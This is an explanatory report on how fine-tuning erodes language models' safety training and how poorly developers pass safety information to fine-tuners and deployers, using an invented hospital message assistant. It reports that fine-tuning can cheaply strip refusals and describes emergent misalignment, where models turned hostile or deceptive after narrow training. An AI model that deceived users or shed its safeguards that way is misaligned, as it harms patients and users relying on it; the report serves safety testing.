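# Who Is Responsible for Safety Testing Fine-Tuned AI Models? Information Gaps Between Developers and Deployers

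## Who makes, fine-tunes and deploys an AI model?

Many organisations that use a large language model did not build it. They take a model that another company trained, adapt it to their own work and put the result into a product. One common way of adapting a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The company that built the model will usually have run safety evaluations, which test whether the model behaves harmfully or has dangerous capabilities. But it ran them before the model was fine-tuned, and the firms that later adapt or deploy the model may know little about the results or how the developer trained it.

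### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model produces text by predicting one token after another, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. In pretraining, the most expensive stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error whenever the model mispredicts the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, puts the duration of pretraining at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, including harmful text.

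Safety training comes next. Developers collect examples of good answers and train the model on them. They also have people compare answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward the kind people preferred. To teach the model to decline dangerous requests, they include such requests in training and reward refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer who trains a model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. The result is a single set of weights, with no separate safety module that a later fine-tuner could leave alone. The same weights encode the tendency to refuse, the grammar and the medical knowledge, so further training that changes them may also change how the model refuses.

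A fine-tune starts from a base model, which has usually already gone through safety training, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for a model straight out of pretraining. Fine-tuning works the same way as pretraining but on a far smaller scale. The fine-tuner, the organisation that modifies someone else's model in this way, prepares examples of the behaviour it wants, such as questions with good answers. It then runs the model over them a few times, adjusting the weights as it goes. Each run through the whole dataset is called a pass, or epoch. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to a review of fine-tuning techniques that Williams and colleagues cite.

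Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose one of them, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to W the product of two thin matrices, B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so the model computes with W + BA. The fine-tuner trains only B and A, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the count in W. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less data, and full fine-tuning for its higher potential quality.

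LoRA changes a model even though the file of original weights, W, stays the same, because every answer now comes from W plus the adapter, BA. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) counts an adapter as part of the model because it adjusts the model's parameters and nobody uses it on its own.

Unlike fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval leave the model's weights unchanged. A company can put standing instructions in front of every conversation (a system prompt), or have software look up relevant documents and paste them into the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation). Sun and colleagues place both outside the model, in the surrounding AI system, along with the user interface and most of the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Prompts and retrieved documents can still affect safety, so a product that relies on them needs its own tests. But the developer's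 test results are at least for the model that product uses, whereas after fine-tuning they are for an earlier version.

### The chain of actors

Several organisations can be involved in getting an AI model from pretraining to its users. The developer builds the base model. A host stores it and offers it as a download or as a service run on the host's own machines. The fine-tuner adapts the model. The deployer, which may be the same firm as the fine-tuner, puts the model or product into use. Users, such as nurses or patients, read the output.

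Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang drew a more detailed map of this kind in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, after a workshop that the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, held with the code-hosting company GitHub in April 2024. One of their examples of a fine-tuned model is Meditron, a version of Meta's Llama for medicine. They caution against reading the map as a fixed sequence, because some steps happen in parallel or repeat, and fine-tuning may not happen at all.

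Many firms are in the middle of the chain, though nobody seems to have a proper count. Williams and colleagues report that the model hub Hugging Face held over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Both figures are only rough guides to the number of firms, because one person can upload dozens of models and an Azure customer need not fine-tune anything. Their term "downstream developer" is also broader than "fine-tuner" because it includes firms that only build software around a model.

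One firm often has several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that some cloud providers also train models and distribute applications, and that a company can be upstream of one organisation and downstream of another. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sell the results as assistants for attorneys. In such an arrangement, the developer is also the host and supplies the base model and computing power, while the customer provides the data and knowledge of the field.

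The names of the roles differ between texts, which causes confusion. In the EU AI Act, the "provider" is, roughly, whoever develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is whoever uses the system in their work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes this terminology as unhelpful. It uses "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, and "user" for the Act's deployer. A hospital that buys a finished tool is therefore a deployer under the Act and a user in the paper's terms.

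Knowledge is unevenly spread along the chain. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how others will use them. The firms in the middle customise the model for the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation at the end understands its own use best but may not know about faults already found earlier in the chain.

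Reed and colleagues also offer several explanations for why warnings are not passed down the chain. Firms keep information to themselves for commercial reasons. A firm may also create a risk without noticing it. Other risks arise only from the combination of what different firms contributed, so they first appear when the product is in use. Documents passed down the chain cannot warn of these risks until someone has tested the combination. Reed and colleagues base their explanations on legal scholarship, not a survey of firms, so they do not show how often each one applies.

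### Downloaded weights and fine-tuning APIs

How much each party can see and change depends largely on how the fine-tuner accesses the model. If the model is open-weight, the fine-tuner downloads the weights and trains them on machines it owns or rents. If the fine-tuner uses a fine-tuning API (an application programming interface, through which one program sends requests to another), it uploads its training data, and the developer or a cloud host runs the training and keeps the resulting model on its servers.

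| | Downloaded weights | Fine-tuning API |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees neither the new training data nor the use. Cannot recall the weights or impose an update. | Can screen data, monitor use and withdraw the model if it runs the service itself. May see none of this if a separate cloud host runs it. |
| Host | Can take the file off its site, but cannot reach copies elsewhere. | Processes the data and runs the model. Can stop a training job or block deployment. |
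| Fine-tuner | Can inspect and change every weight. Lacks the developer's unpublished data and test results. | Chooses the examples and some settings. Sees outputs but not weights, and lacks the same unpublished material. |
| Deployer that buys the product | Sees outputs and whatever the fine-tuner passes on. | Sees the same, and depends on the host to keep the service running. |

Williams and colleagues note that a fine-tuner with access to a model's weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks it has introduced than one that works through an API. It also has to rely more on itself, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot be sure that anyone will install a corrected version, whereas the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to all customers at once.

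Sun and colleagues observe that companies often sell a bare model together with safety filters and system prompts, and call the whole bundle a "model". Someone who downloads only the weights does not get filters that run as separate software, so a good test result for the bundle may not hold for the weights alone.

Fine-tuning APIs can add checks that a download lacks. According to its Azure documentation, Microsoft automatically screens a customer's training data, stops the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity, and evaluates the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. These checks are useful but general. The sample error message lists hate, self-harm and violence, so a model that gave patients bad advice about their medicines could plausibly pass.

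A cloud company may list a model in its catalogue without having tested it. Microsoft says it has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly but not the others on offer, including Anthropic's models and open models from Hugging Face. It tells customers to run their own safety evaluations in either case.

When one company develops a model and another hosts it, the developer can know as little about a customer's fine-tuning as if the customer had downloaded the weights. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, lets customers fine-tune other companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists both Anthropic's closed Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's open-weight Llama models, so customers can also fine-tune open-weight models through an API. AWS promises in *Customize your applications* never to share customers' data with model providers.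 Those providers also have no access to the accounts in which their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. These protections are a good reason for a hospital with patient records to choose Bedrock, but they also mean that Anthropic or Meta would not learn from Bedrock what a customer had trained their models to do.

Access to fine-tuning through APIs has recently become more limited. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models, when their owners will need to find and test replacements. Other hosts still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation, for example,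 still covers tuning jobs on Google's own models.

### An invented example: the hospital's message assistant

In an invented example, a software company wants to sell hospitals a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages. It downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, which the developer pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and then safety-trained. The company fine-tunes the model in three passes over 5,000 patient messages with staff replies, about 400 tokens each. It sells the result to a hospital, which connects it to the website where patients send their messages.

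Three passes over the 2-million-token dataset make 6 million tokens, or one part in 2.5 million of the 15 trillion used in pretraining. The computing needed to train a model of a given size is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the company's share of the total computing is about as small, which is why a firm with a modest budget can fine-tune a model. However, the ratio is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed, because fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken safety training.

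The developer, which has never heard of the software company, tested the original model before releasing it, including whether it refused dangerous requests. The software company kept some of the messages out of training and measured how accurately the fine-tuned model answered them. Its customers had asked about accuracy, and it assumed the developer was responsible for safety. The hospital tested nothing because it assumed a specialist supplier would have done so. As a result, nobody has checked how the model patients now use responds to someone who mentions suicide, or to someone who describes chest pain and asks whether it can wait until Monday.

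No one in the chain had all the information needed for such a test, either. The developer knew how it had trained the model to refuse and where that training was limited. The company knew what was in the 5,000 messages and which settings it had used. The hospital's staff knew what worried patients write. Who should have tested the fine-tuned model for safety, and what did each of them need to know?

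## Does a base model's safety testing still hold after fine-tuning?

The software company in the hospital example could rely on the developer's tests only if fine-tuning left the model's safety behaviour roughly as it was. Researchers check this by giving the same harmful requests to a model before and after fine-tuning and counting how many each version answers. They usually call the share of requests a model answers the attack success rate or the compliance rate, even when the requests involve no trick. Another language model typically judges the responses, because a study can produce many thousands of them. An unintended change in the rate, up or down, is one form of safety drift.

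### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Most later work builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), which found that two models became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless data, though the decline was smaller than after training on harmful examples. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat directly and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning API. Their harmless training sets included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with helpful answers. To test safety, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5.

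Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations: a model might forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training that rewards only helpfulness might upset the developer's balance between helping and refusing. They imagined a chatbot for high-school students whose makers trust the original safety training and never check whether it survived. They also showed that someone can deliberately and cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) took this as a sign that such training uncovers behaviour already in the model.

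Both models are now several generations old. Studies from 2026 also find safety drift in newer models, but the drift does not always make them less safe.

### The direction of the change varies

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested 100 models, including widely deployed medical and legal fine-tunes and open models that they compared before and after controlled fine-tuning. They used both general safety benchmarks and field-specific ones. The changes were large and uneven, and models often improved on some benchmarks while getting worse on others.

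The developer's results are hard to use even as a starting point, because Khan and colleagues found no consistent loss of safety that a fine-tuner could allow for. Their benchmarks also disagreed, so a firm could run one test, see an improvement and miss a decline that another test would have caught. Khan and colleagues conclude that someone has to test the fine-tuned model again, in conditions relevant to its use.

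Medical models show the same mixed pattern. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 of them with their general-purpose counterparts. In a simulated patient room, each model controlled a robot attendant and received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. Seven of the 14 medical models broke principles of medical ethics less often than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models were safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. The MedGemma version with 4 billion weights did worse than its counterpart, but the version with 27 billion did better.

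On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than their base models', a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). The average is of little use to a hospital, which will deploy one model and needs to know whether that model's rate rose or fell. Being no worse than the base model is also a low standard here, since all 17 models in the Llama family, for example, had violation rates above 60%.

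### A test in English can miss a change in Portuguese

The language of the training data can help determine whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less safe. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English with the help of a language model, checked that none touched on safety, and had them translated into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small open-weight models, with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, on one language at a time. Counting repeats and variations, they tested 357 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, in English and in the fine-tuning language.

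After fine-tuning in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Fine-tuning in English hardly changed its results on English tests, and fine-tuning in other languages generally made it refuse more in English. A company that adapted this model for Brazil and tested it only in English could well have concluded that it had become safer.

The smaller Gemma-3-1B became less safe in English too. It answered 30.2% of the harmful English requests before fine-tuning, 65.5% after fine-tuning in English and 76.8% after fine-tuning in Hindi. Hawkins and colleagues had deliberately chosen settings that change a model strongly. With gentler settings, the model answered 44.1% after fine-tuning in English and 44.8% after fine-tuning in Hindi, so it still became less safe, but by a much smaller amount.

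Some models answered fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning. Qwen3-0.6B answered 83.2% of harmful English requests before fine-tuning and 36.5% after training in Hindi. But it also followed fewer harmless instructions after fine-tuning, which suggests that it had become worse at answering anything. Some of the increases in harmful answers are also ambiguous. Before fine-tuning, the models usually answered fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English, so part of the later increase may reflect a better command of the language.

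Automated judges add to the uncertainty because human readers don't always agree with them. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned IBM's Granite 4.1 3B on harmless multilingual data. A classifier labeled 19.2% of the model's Korean answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 40.3% after, with no detectable change in English. The rise was similar when the training data contained no Korean. But a human reader who compared answers to 150 Korean prompts marked 83 answers unsafe before fine-tuning and 84 after. A second reader also found no rise, while two others, who read a smaller sample, did. The researchers call the rise likely but not established.

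### Customer messages and medical consultations

In an experiment reported in *SafeTune* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, producing a model similar to the hospital's message assistant. The share of requests it refused on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. For instance, it began to answer questions about how to make illegal substances. Its score on a test of medical knowledge barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%. The software company in the example measured only accuracy, so it would have missed the drop in refusals.

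Customer-service data can have a similar effect. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh trained open models with up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages about bookings. The average rate at which the models strongly refused SORRY-Bench requests fell from 42.6% to single digits. The loss was worst when the messages still contained personal details. Models trained on those messages also gave harmful answers that leaked personal details, at rates of 10% or more. Removing names and phone numbers for privacy may therefore also limit the damage to safety, though it will not prevent it.

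Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found much smaller changes. He used a form of LoRA to fine-tune three models, with between 1 and 2.6 billion weights, on healthcare, legal or financial data. One of them, TinyLlama, had refused nothing before fine-tuning, so it had no safety behaviour to lose. The other two answered more HarmBench requests in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the average increase was only 3.3 percentage points. The share of requests one model answered first appeared to rise from 13% to 70% after legal training, because the program that counted refusals had missed those written with curly apostrophes. The corrected figures were 8.5% and 10.2%.

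Even a modest rise in the rate of harmful answers can be large compared with the rate the developer measured. The biggest rise in Paramkusham's study was in Gemma-2 2B, from 1.5% to 11.8% after healthcare training. That is about ten percentage points, but nearly eight times the rate a hospital would have expected from the base model's test.

The type of training data may explain part of the gap between these results. Paramkusham's healthcare data consisted of multiple-choice exam questions and research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, whereas the *SafeTune* model learned from consultations. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open-ended questions and answers were more likely to weaken safety, and that the most damaging examples tended to have longer answers. If that is right, messages from patients are among the riskier data to train on. The comparison between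 Paramkusham's study and *SafeTune* is rough because they also used different models and training settings.

A hospital needs a model to do more than refuse dangerous requests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts, using tests closer to clinical work. The tests measured, among other things, whether a model copes with contradictory information, keeps its priorities in order and treats demographic groups alike. The medical version did worse on all six safety measures. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it is evidence against the assumption that medical training makes a model safer for medical use.

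### How little training it takes

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model stays safe if the fine-tuning dataset is small enough. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on between 100 and 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, making five passes through each dataset. With full fine-tuning and 20 examples per update, the smallest dataset changed the weights only 25 times. The table shows how many harmful requests the models then answered and how they scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would earn about 25%.

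| Model and method | Harmful requests answered: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU score: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
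| Qwen 2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning caused the largest rises, but it also did a lot of other damage. After 5,000 examples, the Llama model's knowledge score was close to guessing, so a firm would probably notice and start again with gentler settings. The result for Llama with LoRA is more worrying in practice because the model would have passed an ordinary quality check. After 5,000 examples, it answered 44.8% of harmful requests but had lost only about three points of general knowledge. LoRA did protect both models when the dataset was tiny, and it protected Qwen fairly well throughout.

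Guo and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether a base model's safety score predicts how it will behave after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning on Alpaca, they gave two copies of the Llama model extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Both copies then refused every harmful request in the test. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the first answered 85.7% of the requests and the second 59.6%. The original model, which had answered 6.2% before fine-tuning, answered 75.4% afterward, so the earlier scores did not correctly rank the three models by their later safety. To learn how well a model's refusals will survive further training, a developer would have to fine-tune it and test it again.

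### Why refusals weaken

The leading explanation is that the model still detects harmful requests but has become more likely to answer them. In a safety-trained model, harmful requests produce different activations (the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) from harmless ones. The later layers turn that difference into a refusal, which often begins with words such as "I'm sorry". Harmless fine-tuning data pairs requests with helpful answers, so each update makes the model slightly more likely to begin with an answer. The data contains no refusals, so it does nothing to reinforce refusing. Eventually the tendency to answer can outweigh the tendency to refuse, even when the request is harmful.

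Zhang and colleagues tested this idea on Llama3-8B. They calculated the difference between the model's average activations on answers that complied with harmful requests and on answers that refused. This gave them a direction in activation space that corresponds to compliance. They found a direction for harmfulness in a similar way, by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's activations on harmful prompts had moved a long way towards compliance but only slightly along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. The title of *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) states the same result, that a simple classifier can still identify harmful requests from the activations.

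Guo and colleagues measured how strongly a model favored refusing over answering at each layer by subtracting its score for the most likely compliant word from its score for the most likely refusal word. In the safety-trained model, the difference became positive towards the last layers, so the model refused. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal still rose, but the score for compliance rose earlier and higher, and the difference never became positive.

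Refusals were easy to restore, as we would expect if fine-tuning only overrides them. Ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Forcing the answer to begin with an apology, which doesn't change the weights, cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the copy with more safety training and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the other. This fits the view, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes in its survey of the field, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

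Another of Guo and colleagues' experiments is weaker evidence than it appears. They concluded that the final layer was the main cause of the change because copying its activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the difference between refusing and answering. But a model computes its next word almost directly from those activations, so copying them would restore most of the behaviour wherever in the network the change began.

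A second group of explanations concerns the weights. A model's weights can be pictured as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and each training update moves that point slightly. If refusals depend on only a few directions in that space, an update intended to teach medicine can accidentally shift the model along one of them. Some researchers attribute the loss of safety to particular harmless examples whose updates happen to weaken refusals. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. This selection reduced the damage, but most of it remained. The model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

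Guo and colleagues suggest that refusals fail because fine-tuning makes them more sensitive to small changes in the weights. They calculated the gradient g, which shows how a small change in each weight would alter the log-probability of a refusal. They then averaged ggᵀ over 100 harmful requests and took its largest eigenvalue, which measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue was 11.2 times as high as before in one part of the final layer. The equivalent figure for answering science questions was only 1.2 times as high. This difference could explain why refusals fail before knowledge does, but it does not by itself prove that the greater sensitivity caused the failures.

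*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* examines whether similarity between the fine-tuning data and the data the developer used to teach refusals affects how well the guardrails hold. If it does, a fine-tuner would need to know something about the developer's data to judge the risk of its own.

Fine-tuners cannot yet use any of these explanations in place of testing. Hawkins and colleagues found that models that had moved only slightly from their base were not reliably safer. In five of their six models, fine-tuning in English moved the internal representation of harmful requests furthest but often changed behaviour least. Small movements went with more compliance in the Llama models and with more refusals in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

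Even when refusals are easy to restore, a model still needs testing to check that the repair was applied at the right strength. When *SafeTune* applied one repair to a medical model at full strength, the model's refusal rate fell to 13.5% and its medical score fell to 20.7%. Applying the same method at a lower strength raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0% and left the medical score almost unchanged.

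### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also affect how a model answers harmless questions. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave across many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with programming. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson on security. It therefore depended on the model seeming to learn to deceive someone, not on the code alone.

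*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends this work to models that process images as well as text. In one example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of images described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture it was shown, and an automated judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. Further training on harmless examples undid only part of the damage. The model then gave a judgemental and stereotyped description, which scored 55. The first score is hard to interpret, though, because inventing a skydiving scene looks more like a malfunction than ill intent.

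It is unclear how often ordinary business data has such effects. The original experiments used flawed training examples, which most companies do not set out to collect. But a company that trains on thousands of old staff replies may include careless or misleading ones without knowing it. Choudhari and Singh asked their booking assistants philosophical questions from the research on emergent misalignment and found a milder problem. The models often returned to the subject of their training data, and those trained on personal details sometimes disclosed them where they were irrelevant. Testing only with harmful requests, or only with questions about bookings, would have missed this.

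### Larger models and harm to real users

Most of these experiments used open-weight models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Many products use models of that size, including the invented hospital assistant, but the results are less informative about fine-tuned versions of the largest models. Some results suggest that size helps. In Hawkins and colleagues' study, the models with 3 or 4 billion weights generally changed less than the smaller ones, and the larger MedGemma became safer while the smaller one became less safe. Guo and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to the most advanced models. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a leading closed model, but that was in 2023.

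A refusal rate is also only an indirect measure of harm, so these studies are much better evidence that a model's behaviour has changed than of how much harm the change would do. The experiments did not track whether a product's users were hurt. Few patients will ask a hospital's website how to build a bomb, and the answer might be useless or easy to find elsewhere. A model could refuse every request in HarmBench and still tell someone with chest pain to wait several days before seeing a doctor. More refusals are not always an improvement, since a model should help a patient who mentions suicide rather than refuse to respond.

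Unsafe behaviour may do more harm when a model can act as well as write. According to *Safety Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents*, companies routinely adapt coding agents, which edit and test software, to their own code and tools. The paper argues that this can bring back unsafe behaviour even as the quality of the agents' work holds steady or improves. The danger in Nakao and Takemoto's robot study also came from what the model would do to a patient, although the robot was only simulated.

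Separate filters offer some protection because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change them. But many filters are themselves language models, which firms may also fine-tune. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports tests of three such filters before and after training on harmless data from the Alpaca dataset. For one filter, a keyword search classed 3 of 20 answers to harmful prompts as ambiguous before the training and all 20 afterwards. Twenty prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but a firm that fine-tunes its filter would be unwise to assume that it still works.

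## What do developers disclose about the models others fine-tune?

A company that has to retest a fine-tuned model usually starts with whatever the developer published about the original. The developer's results would give it a baseline, and a proper description of the tests would let it repeat them. Developers publish most of this information, if at all, in model cards and system cards.

### Model cards and system cards

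A model card is a document that describes how a developer made a model, how well the model performs and what its limits are. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format at Google in 2019, and Hugging Face later adopted it. On Hugging Face, a card is a text file on the model's page with a block of machine-readable details at the top. The standard template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave them out.

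Large developers publish longer documents, called system cards, for their most capable models. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on the training data, the crowd workers involved, testing during development, testing by outsiders and the release decision. It also reports evaluations under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A system card can also cover the filters and other safeguards around a model.

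### An audit of 500 model cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, but only 75.2% had what the researchers call safety-specific fields. Most named a licence, but only about a fifth referred to an acceptable use policy.

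The researchers searched the cards for words related to 12 categories of risk from NIST, the US standards agency. They found terms for information security in the documentation of 288 models, terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in 256, and terms for harmful bias in 183.

Among the 500 models, all of them popular, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words a card contained. The developer's identity was a better guide. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the words, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models few. The audit can't establish whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones, because it included only popular models. But it suggests that, for a fine-tuner choosing between two widely used models, a higher download count is not a sign of better documentation.

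Chae and colleagues' first main criticism is that developers often make safety claims too vague to act on. A developer may warn in a model card that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test, any failure it saw or the conditions under which safety broke down. The software company in the hospital example could not learn from such a warning which requests to try, whether the model was weaker in role-play or long conversations, or what failure rate to expect before fine-tuning.

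Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way how other models influenced theirs. A developer may train a model on text that another model wrote, teach it to imitate another model's answers or have another model grade its responses. They call the result a hidden heritage problem. A fine-tuner may be unable to tell whether a model learned to refuse from its developer's safety training or by copying a different company's model. In the second case, the other company may have published relevant tests or known faults, but the fine-tuner has no reason to look for them.

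The paper argues for reform but gives no count of how many cards have either problem. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 32,111 model cards that also found notable gaps in how developers described limitations and evaluations, so this audit is not the only evidence for the general complaint.

The keyword counts are much weaker evidence. The search terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers included any word beginning with "capabilit", and those for information security included "capabilities" and "availability". A mention of a model's coding capabilities would therefore have counted in both categories, which may be why they ranked highest. A note about the software environment needed to run a model would have counted as a mention of environmental impact.

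The 75.2% figure seems to come from the same search. If so, it probably overstates the share of cards with useful safety information, since a card could match on a single ordinary word. The finding that about a quarter of cards don't match is more reliable, because a card with none of these words is very unlikely to describe a safety test, though the developer may have reported its tests in a separate paper. Longer cards are also more likely to match, so differences between developers may partly reflect how much each one writes.

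Chae and colleagues also point out that safety information can become separated from a model as people modify and redistribute it. Someone who downloads the fifth version of a fine-tune may find a model card that describes only the latest changes, or one copied from a model that behaved differently.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far fewer models than the audit but draws on more than their model cards. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on what they had disclosed about their flagship models. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use and effects.

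Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public sources with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A low score may therefore partly reflect a company's unwillingness to participate.

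Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new in 2025 and the researchers had tightened others. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%.

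The table shows the percentage of indicators that six of the companies met on the topics most relevant to fine-tuners. The first four companies released their flagship models as open weights.

| Topic | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired data | 17% | 17% | 33% | 100% | 25% | 8% | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
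| Capabilities and their evaluation | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| Risks and their evaluation | 0% | 20% | 20% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Safety measures in the model | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| Protections for downstream use | 40% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Developers that released their models' weights were therefore not always open about safety. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues count among the most influential open developers, disclosed less about risks than Anthropic and OpenAI did for their closed models. Anyone fine-tuning Qwen 3 had access to all its weights but could not learn from Alibaba which safety tests the model had passed or failed.

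Companies were most secretive about training data. Eight of the 13 met none of the five indicators on its size and make-up. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed how much data they had used but not the mix of languages or subjects. A company adapting one of their models for Brazil would not know how much Portuguese the base model was trained on, which matters because Hawkins and colleagues found that the effects of fine-tuning on safety vary by language.

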